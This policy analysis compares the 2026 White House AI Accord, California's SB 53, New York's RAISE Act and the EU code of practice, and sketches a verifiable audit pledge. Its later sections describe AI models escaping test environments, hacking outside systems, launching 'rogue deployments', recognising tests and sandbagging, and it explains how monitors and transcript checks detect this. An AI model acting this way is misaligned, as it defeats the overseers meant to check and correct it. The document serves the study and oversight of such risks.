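Each company chooses its own auditor. The Accord requires the auditor to be independent but does not define independence, and the government neither approves the choice nor keeps a list of qualified firms. American public companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law requires them to have their accounts audited under published standards, a regulator inspects the auditing firms, and investors can read the auditor's opinion.

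The Accord also gives the auditor no right to examine unreleased models, read internal test results or interview staff, so access will depend on the contract. An auditor who can attack a model directly might find a weakness that a summary of the monitoring would not show.

Even with full access, the auditor only has to assess whether the controls work as the company intended, not whether they are good enough. Suppose one company designs a monitor to catch 99% of a model's attempts to leave its test environment, and another designs one to catch 60%. If both monitors perform as designed, both auditors can report that the controls are operating as intended. The chemical industry's Responsible Care audits had a similar weakness. The minimum standards due in January could set a floor for all six companies, but the companies will write those standards themselves.

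The auditor reports to the board committee. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's report, give it to the government or disclose that the auditor found a serious problem. An outsider may therefore learn that an audit took place but not what the auditor found.

The government has other ways to learn about the models. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). In October the task force told AI companies to report incidents in which their models misbehaved, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). These channels could expose a problem that a company's auditor missed, but they inform officials rather than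 the public. Since December, the task force and the companies have communicated through the industry's Frontier Model Forum.

### What supporters and critics say

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the Accord as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The vice president presented it as an example of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Supporters can also point out that the companies had deadlines nine weeks after signing, far sooner than a federal agency could have written a rule.

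The best argument for the Accord's design is that it lets safety warnings bypass a company's executives. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the Accord, the team that checks the controls reports to independent directors, which would make it harder for them to claim later that they hadn't been warned. Shareholders can sue directors who knowingly ignore serious warnings. Such suits seldom succeed, but the risk of one gives directors a personal reason to read the team's reports.

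This benefit depends on the directors. A committee that trusts the chief executive may accept an assurance that the problem is under control, and the Accord gives the internal team no one else to report it to.

The main criticism is that the Accord names no penalty and nobody to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Some who welcomed it disagree about how much it settles. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as completing the job, while Dario Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

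The task force is the closest thing the Accord has to an enforcer. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, helps to lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). In October the task force warned the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", without specifying what would follow. Its aims are mixed, since its job also includes preventing excessive regulation, according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report should appear in the first half of February 2027. Both of the Accord's deadlines will have passed by then, and the report could include the first official account of who met them,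 although nothing obliges the task force to give one.

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken public privacy promises as deception. It might do the same to an AI company that advertised an outside audit it never had. It would struggle to bring a case over a promise of "robust" controls, since the company could argue that its controls were robust. The FTC would also have to choose to bring a case under a president who favours self-policing.

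The Accord's effect will probably vary by company. OpenAI began its pilot with METR and three other outside evaluators in November, and might count that as hiring an auditor. A company like xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's July index, would have to change more to comply.

### Three laws that cover some of the same ground

Laws already require AI companies to describe how they manage severe risks and to report certain failures. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Companies can use the code of practice for general-purpose AI to comply with the EU act.

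| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; report with each new frontier model | Safety framework and information about new models | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary |
| Sent to government | Serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Serious incidents within 72 hours | Full frameworks and model reports; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
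| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforceable from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2026 |

California can charge at most $1 million for one violation, which a company with annual revenue of $20 billion earns in about 26 minutes. The highest European fine for the same company would be $600 million.

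None of these laws requires the board committee that the Accord calls for. The two state laws also do not require a company to hire an outside auditor, although SB 53 requires it to disclose how much it used outside evaluators. The European code calls for independent evaluators to test the riskiest models, with some exceptions.

### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards they apply and how they protect the model's weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously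 injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident could involve, for example, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control.

The company must then follow its framework. This turns part of the Seoul commitments into a legal duty, because a company can now be fined for breaking its own published policy. It can also be fined for materially false statements about its compliance. Employees who report dangers are protected from retaliation, which helps the state learn about breaches that no outsider could see.

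California's SB 53 lets a company change its framework. If the change is significant, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in February 2026, it published both, and SB 53 did not require it to keep the promise. The law holds a company to its current policy, even if that policy is much weaker than the one it replaced.

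This may encourage companies to make vague promises. A company that promises to block 95% of dangerous requests breaks the law if it releases a model that blocks only 90% while that promise is in effect. The attorney general would find it much harder to prove a violation if the company had promised only "appropriate" safeguards. SB 53 limits this vagueness by listing subjects that every framework must address, but it sets no minimum level of safety.

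The dispute over whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex depends on how one sentence is read. To bring a case, California's attorney general would have to show that OpenAI had misread its own policy. The office would not say whether it was investigating, so the dispute doesn't show how willing the state is to use its powers.

The public also sees only part of what companies disclose. Incident reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts them from public records requests. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary showing how many serious incidents occurred but not which developers had them, much as the European Commission once published carbon dioxide averages without naming carmakers.

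### New York adds an oversight office

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Both laws require large developers to publish how they handle severe risks, but the RAISE Act gives them less time to report an incident. The act had not taken effect by early December 2026, so New York could not yet enforce it.

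Its main addition is an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, which will oversee the developers and report on them every year. The office can notice a missing or evasive disclosure without waiting for a campaign group to complain. How much it finds will depend on its staff and on whether they question what companies send.

### Europe's code is a pledge backed by a regulator

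The EU combines a binding law, the AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice. Many of the Act's requirements for developers of general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission had independent experts draw up the code, which was published in July 2025. A company that signs and follows the code can use it to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that refuse to sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them.

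OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A year later, Meta signed the White House Accord, which no regulator could enforce. This fits the concern that companies prefer unenforceable promises, though it is only one company's choice, and its objections to the European code may have been sincere.

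The safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk" under the Act. The law presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must send the AI Office its safety framework and, before selling a new model in the EU, a report on the model's risks and safeguards. The public may see only a summary, but the AI Office can read the full documents, ask for more information and run its own evaluation. European officials can therefore check far more than Californians can from a company's website.

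The Commission can also order a company to restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the market, which neither state law allows. It has had these enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use them. Companies have until August 2027 to make models they released before August 2025 comply.

### The bills before Congress

In the United States, a company that ignores the Accord might still fear a future federal law. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals before Congress, none of which has passed. Each would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

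- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to others, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

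Any of these would be much stricter than the Accord. Under the MONITOR Act, for instance, a developer would have to satisfy a regulator that could refuse approval. The Accord requires it to satisfy an auditor it hired and its own directors.

The bills are still a distant threat, though. Trump would have to sign one, or two thirds of both houses would have to override his veto, and he has said that AI companies should police themselves. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if it became law in January 2027, it would have little force before the middle of 2028. European carmakers faced a similarly remote threat over carbon dioxide emissions and missed their target.

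The threat of legislation could grow quickly after another serious incident. The Accord followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet, and its signatories have already accepted in writing that legislation may make sense. Congress could also make the Accord's promises enforceable by turning it into law, but a law with the same wording would still let each company pick its auditor and keep the findings private.

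Companies can't count on Congress to exempt them from state laws in the meantime, because none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. If one passed, a developer covered by SB 53 or the RAISE Act would have to comply with a federal regulator as well.

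## Which of the verifiable features AI commitments have and which they lack

Unless Congress passes one of these bills, outsiders will have to judge the AI pledges largely from evidence that the companies agreed to provide. The table shows which of the eight features from the car pledges each of the three AI pledges has. A possible law that is years away does not count as a consequence here, because a similar threat did little to hurry European carmakers.

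| Feature | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable unit with a threshold | Partial: a report on every significant release in scope, but no minimum amount of testing | Partial: one framework per company, but each company sets its own risk thresholds | Partial: one internal team and one outside auditor per company, but no required level of safety |
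| Test outsiders can repeat | Absent: no set procedure for red-teaming | Absent: each company picks its own tests | Absent: auditors check each company's own controls |
| Fixed deadline | Absent | Present: frameworks due by February 2025 | Partial: a date for hiring an auditor, none for finishing an audit |
| Duties on each named firm | Present: each signatory made all the promises | Present: each signatory owed its own framework | Present: each signatory owes all four layers of control |
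| Regular published reports | Partial: on new models, not on compliance | Partial: companies must explain what they are doing, with exceptions and no schedule | Absent: auditors report to the board |
| Compiler independent of the industry | Absent: nobody had the job | Absent: nobody had the job | Absent: the task force may report on compliance but does not have to |
| Outside access to the product | Partial: outside experts test models on the company's terms | Partial: the same promise | Partial: an outside auditor, with no stated right to see unreleased models |
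| Consequence for failing | Absent: the promised legislation never came | Partial: California can now fine large developers that break their own frameworks | Absent: an unspecified warning from the task force |

Of the AI commitments, the Seoul commitments do best, with two features present and four partial. The Accord is two years newer but has only one feature present and three partial, the same as the 2023 commitments. The braking pledge had six present and two partial. This count may be unfair to the Accord, since a good outside auditor could matter more than several weaker features. However, the auditor would report its findings to the company's directors, not the public.

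Part of the Seoul commitments' score is also due to luck, because California's penalty came more than a year later and they did not include it.

None of the three AI pledges has a common place for reporting compliance, whereas the carmakers' letters and yearly figures went into one federal docket. Mascellino reports that Trump published the Accord on Truth Social. According to Stan, the White House posted the December deadlines on the X account Rapid Response 47. A company that hires its auditor on 30 December has no designated place to report it. For the two earlier pledges, researchers had to compile the records.

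Access is only partial because many of the companies' promises concern things they don't sell. Anyone can pay to use a released model and try to misuse it. But a customer can't check how the company guards the model's weights, what the model does without its safety filters, or how employees use unreleased models.

### A vague promise in the form of the braking pledge

Many of these gaps come from how the commitments are worded. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, says its members arrange third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each developer to decide when one is appropriate. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

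The 2023 signatories promised to have outside experts test their models. An invented version of that promise, with the same parts as the braking pledge, might look like this:

| Part | Braking pledge | Invented AI pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A vehicle built for the American market | A release: any model with new weights that the company offers to customers |
| Threshold | 95% of the year's production | 95% of the year's releases, always including the company's most capable model |
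| Test | Two warning tests and a braking test at 12 and 25 mph | An outside evaluator gets at least 14 days' access and completes the current version of a published set of tests before release |
| Reporting period | September to August, with reports due by 31 October | January to December, with reports due by 31 January |
| Public register | A federal docket | A federal docket with one line per release: date, evaluator, days of access, test version |
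| Compiler | NHTSA and IIHS | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models |

The condition about the most capable model closes the loophole that let General Motors leave most of its heavier vehicles without automatic braking. Without that condition, an AI company could test all its minor models and skip the one most likely to be dangerous. The 95% threshold is also stricter for AI companies than it was for automakers, because a company with fewer than 20 releases a year would have to test all of them.

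Suppose a company releases 20 models in a year. Outside evaluators finish testing 13 of them before release, including the most capable one, and four more afterwards. The other three get no outside test. The company scores 13 ÷ 20, or 65%, so it has broken the pledge. It could still truthfully say in a press release that outsiders had tested 85% of its models, since they tested 17 of the 20 at some point.

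The company could improve its score without making anything safer:

- It could call the seven models that missed the deadline "updates" instead of releases. Its score would become 13 ÷ 13, or 100%.
- It could release 120 trivial variants of its models and have an evaluator run the tests on each. Its score would become 133 ÷ 140, or 95%.
- It could give the evaluator an early version of a model and keep training it until the launch.
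- It could keep its strongest model for its own staff and never release it.

Relabelling is easy, so the definition of a release matters more than the percentage. Counting every model with new weights as a release makes relabelling harder. A company could also file a cryptographic hash of each model, a short code calculated from the weights that changes if any of them changes. The hash would serve some of the purposes of a car's identification number, because an auditor with access to the weights could use it to confirm that the company had released the model that the evaluator tested.

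But a hash changes even after a harmless correction, and it stays the same when a company removes a safety filter or connects the model to new tools. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that auditors should look at the whole company, because risk also comes from the surrounding software, the hardware and how managers make decisions. The pledge would need a list of changes that require a new test, and companies would probably argue about what belonged on it.

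The pledge should also cover models that a company uses only internally, which a count of public releases would miss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), those agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge.

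Finally, each company should disclose its starting point, as carmakers did for gear selectors in 2006, by reporting its score for the year before it signed. If an AI company was already testing 90% of its releases, readers would know that the pledge could raise that share by at most 10 percentage points.

### Hazards that are harder to define

The invented pledge requires only that a test take place. The braking pledge also required a result, which was possible because a rear-end crash is a specific physical event that engineers can reproduce on a track. Brundage and colleagues list four broad kinds of AI risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. No single test covers all four, and a model could do well on a test for one risk and badly on a test for another.

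The braking pledge covered only one kind of crash. AI companies could similarly start with one hazard that produces identifiable events, such as models escaping test environments, and report how many cases they found each year.

Those counts could be misleading. A company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that barely looks, so the most careful developer could report the highest count. Police reports are less prone to this problem because carmakers don't write them.

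### Tests that go out of date

The pledge's braking test stayed in use for eight years after the carmakers signed, but AI tests can become useless much sooner. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

*Best Practice* (2026) gives advice on this problem. It was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union. A test is "saturated" when the leading models all score too well for it to distinguish between them. It is contaminated when a model has trained on the questions, so that the model's score overstates its ability.

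Repeating a test exactly can also mislead. IIHS can drive every car at the same target at the same speed, but a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another and reveal little about its abilities. The institutes therefore recommend scoring every model's answers in the same way, while allowing evaluators to adapt their prompts when measuring the most a model can do, but this means two competent evaluators could get different results from the same model.

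A pledge can keep its tests from becoming outdated by naming an organisation to set and update them, as IIHS does for its ratings, instead of specifying the tests in its text. That organisation can also keep the test questions private. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a new programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. The programme runs volunteers' models on data they have not seen. Its first three tasks involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it shows that private testing is practical but provides little evidence about dangerous behaviour.

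The institutes' guidance similarly doesn't cover the tests that would show whether a model might break into someone else's systems. It covers automated tests of what a model can do, but not red-teaming or tests of how likely a model is to misbehave. For agents, which can use tools and work on long tasks, it refers evaluators to other documents.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing their systems. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. A yearly report would therefore be enough for counting how many releases had been tested, but too infrequent to show customers whether a model is still as safe as when it was tested.

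### Models that recognise a test

An ordinary crash test works because a car crashes the same way whether or not it is being tested, but software can behave differently during a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only while they lasted. Engineers had to program that deliberately, whereas an AI model might recognise a test and behave better in it without anyone at the company intending this. A model might also hide an ability by deliberately performing badly, which Brundage and colleagues think will become more likely as models improve.

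Researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road, and the closest equivalent for AI is to monitor models in ordinary use. The Accord's signatories have promised to do this, but outsiders will see the results only if the signatories share them.

Evaluators can also look for clues in what a model writes while it works. For METR's pilot, the companies provided raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. According to NIST, CAISI has built AI tools that search transcripts for signs that a model cheated by getting a good score without doing the task as intended. These methods work only if the model leaves evidence in the text. They can reduce doubt about a good test result, but an evaluator still can't promise that the model will behave the same way after release.

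### Results that are unsafe to publish

IIHS can publish the details of a failed braking test without helping anyone cause a crash, but an evaluator who publishes the exact prompts that made a model explain how to build a weapon may help someone build one. A company also has commercial secrets to protect, and it can cite either concern to withhold results that are merely embarrassing.

The best reply is to separate the details from the conclusion. The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends "selective disclosure", as UK AISI, its British counterpart, explains in a summary of its work. Evaluators state what they tested and how, but withhold material such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards. METR went further in its pilot by telling readers that, except where its report said otherwise, nothing the companies had redacted was important to the report's conclusions. The companies also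 had no right to approve the final report, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an article that recommends the pilot to Congress as a model.

A government can run the most sensitive tests in secret. Under agreements with several developers, CAISI can test models in classified settings, and developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none (NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). This helps officials more than the public. But the invented pledge's register could still list a secret test, because the date, evaluator's name and version number would not help an attacker.

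### Who would do the testing

Insurers pay for IIHS because fewer crashes mean fewer claims. No comparable body tests AI models, and some insurers exclude harm from AI altogether because the risks are new and hard to estimate. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits could supply the data insurers need. If insurers then covered AI accidents, they would have a reason to fund their own testing, but that would take years even if it worked.

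The contrast with cars is smaller than it first appears, since IIHS was slow to rate heavy pickups and vans, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues cite cases in which American and British government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

CAISI's work still differs from IIHS ratings in two ways. IIHS can buy a car without the maker's consent, while CAISI needs a developer to provide an unreleased model. NIST also announced the total number of evaluations without listing the models or the results, so buyers can't use the evaluations to compare companies.

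Private evaluators could do more of the testing, but people disagree about which ones to trust. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI. Aswad (2026) questions in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will provide meaningful oversight. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors hired under the Accord, which is a fair question, although Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter rules about who can do the job.

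The most specific answer so far comes from more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations who signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) eleven days before the Accord. They set five conditions for evaluators who work inside a company:

1. The company must not own or govern the evaluator, give it other significant business, or make its pay depend on what it finds.
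2. The company should use several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators can speak directly to the board and publish their findings, after a time-limited process for removing sensitive details.
4. The company can't punish them for unwelcome findings, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. They get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from some customer data.

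The Accord, by comparison, doesn't define "independent". Many of the letter's signatories run or work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in companies hiring more evaluators on better terms. That doesn't make the conditions unreasonable. Most resemble rules that already apply to financial auditors, and some organisations already use a written standard, AEF-1, that sets out similar terms, with METR's pilot given as an example in the letter.

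Brundage and colleagues would add an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would make it riskier for auditors to approve a client's controls without examining them closely. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Such a body could cover more models than CAISI does, but if the developers pay for it and choose its leaders, it will be less independent of them than IIHS is of carmakers.

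### What companies could add now

Most of the missing features don't depend on knowing how to measure an AI system's safety. The Accord's signatories could use their minimum standards, due in January, to set a date for the first completed audit, name their auditors in a public register, and publish a short statement of what each auditor found and what the company removed. They could also specify auditors' access in the standards instead of leaving it to private contracts. CAISI or another government body could put the results in one table. These steps would take some staff time and cause the companies some embarrassment.

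Companies can't yet write a repeatable safety test with a pass mark, the AI equivalent of "slows the car by at least 10 mph", for most serious risks. They can already agree to record whether testing took place, as in the invented pledge. A pass mark for refusing dangerous questions is probably feasible if the test-setter keeps the questions private and replaces them often. For an agent that might sabotage its developer's work or hide what it can do, researchers first need better ways to tell whether its behaviour in a test is genuine.

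Brundage and colleagues make a similar distinction for audits as a whole, describing four levels of assurance. They recommend the first, which matches the best current practice, for all frontier developers. They propose the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now even a thorough audit depends partly on the company's honesty.

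A consequence for failing needs no new measurement either, but companies are unlikely to impose one on themselves. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits of the AI systems they buy, which could happen sooner. A developer that skipped its audit would then lose sales, much as a carmaker can after a poor rating.
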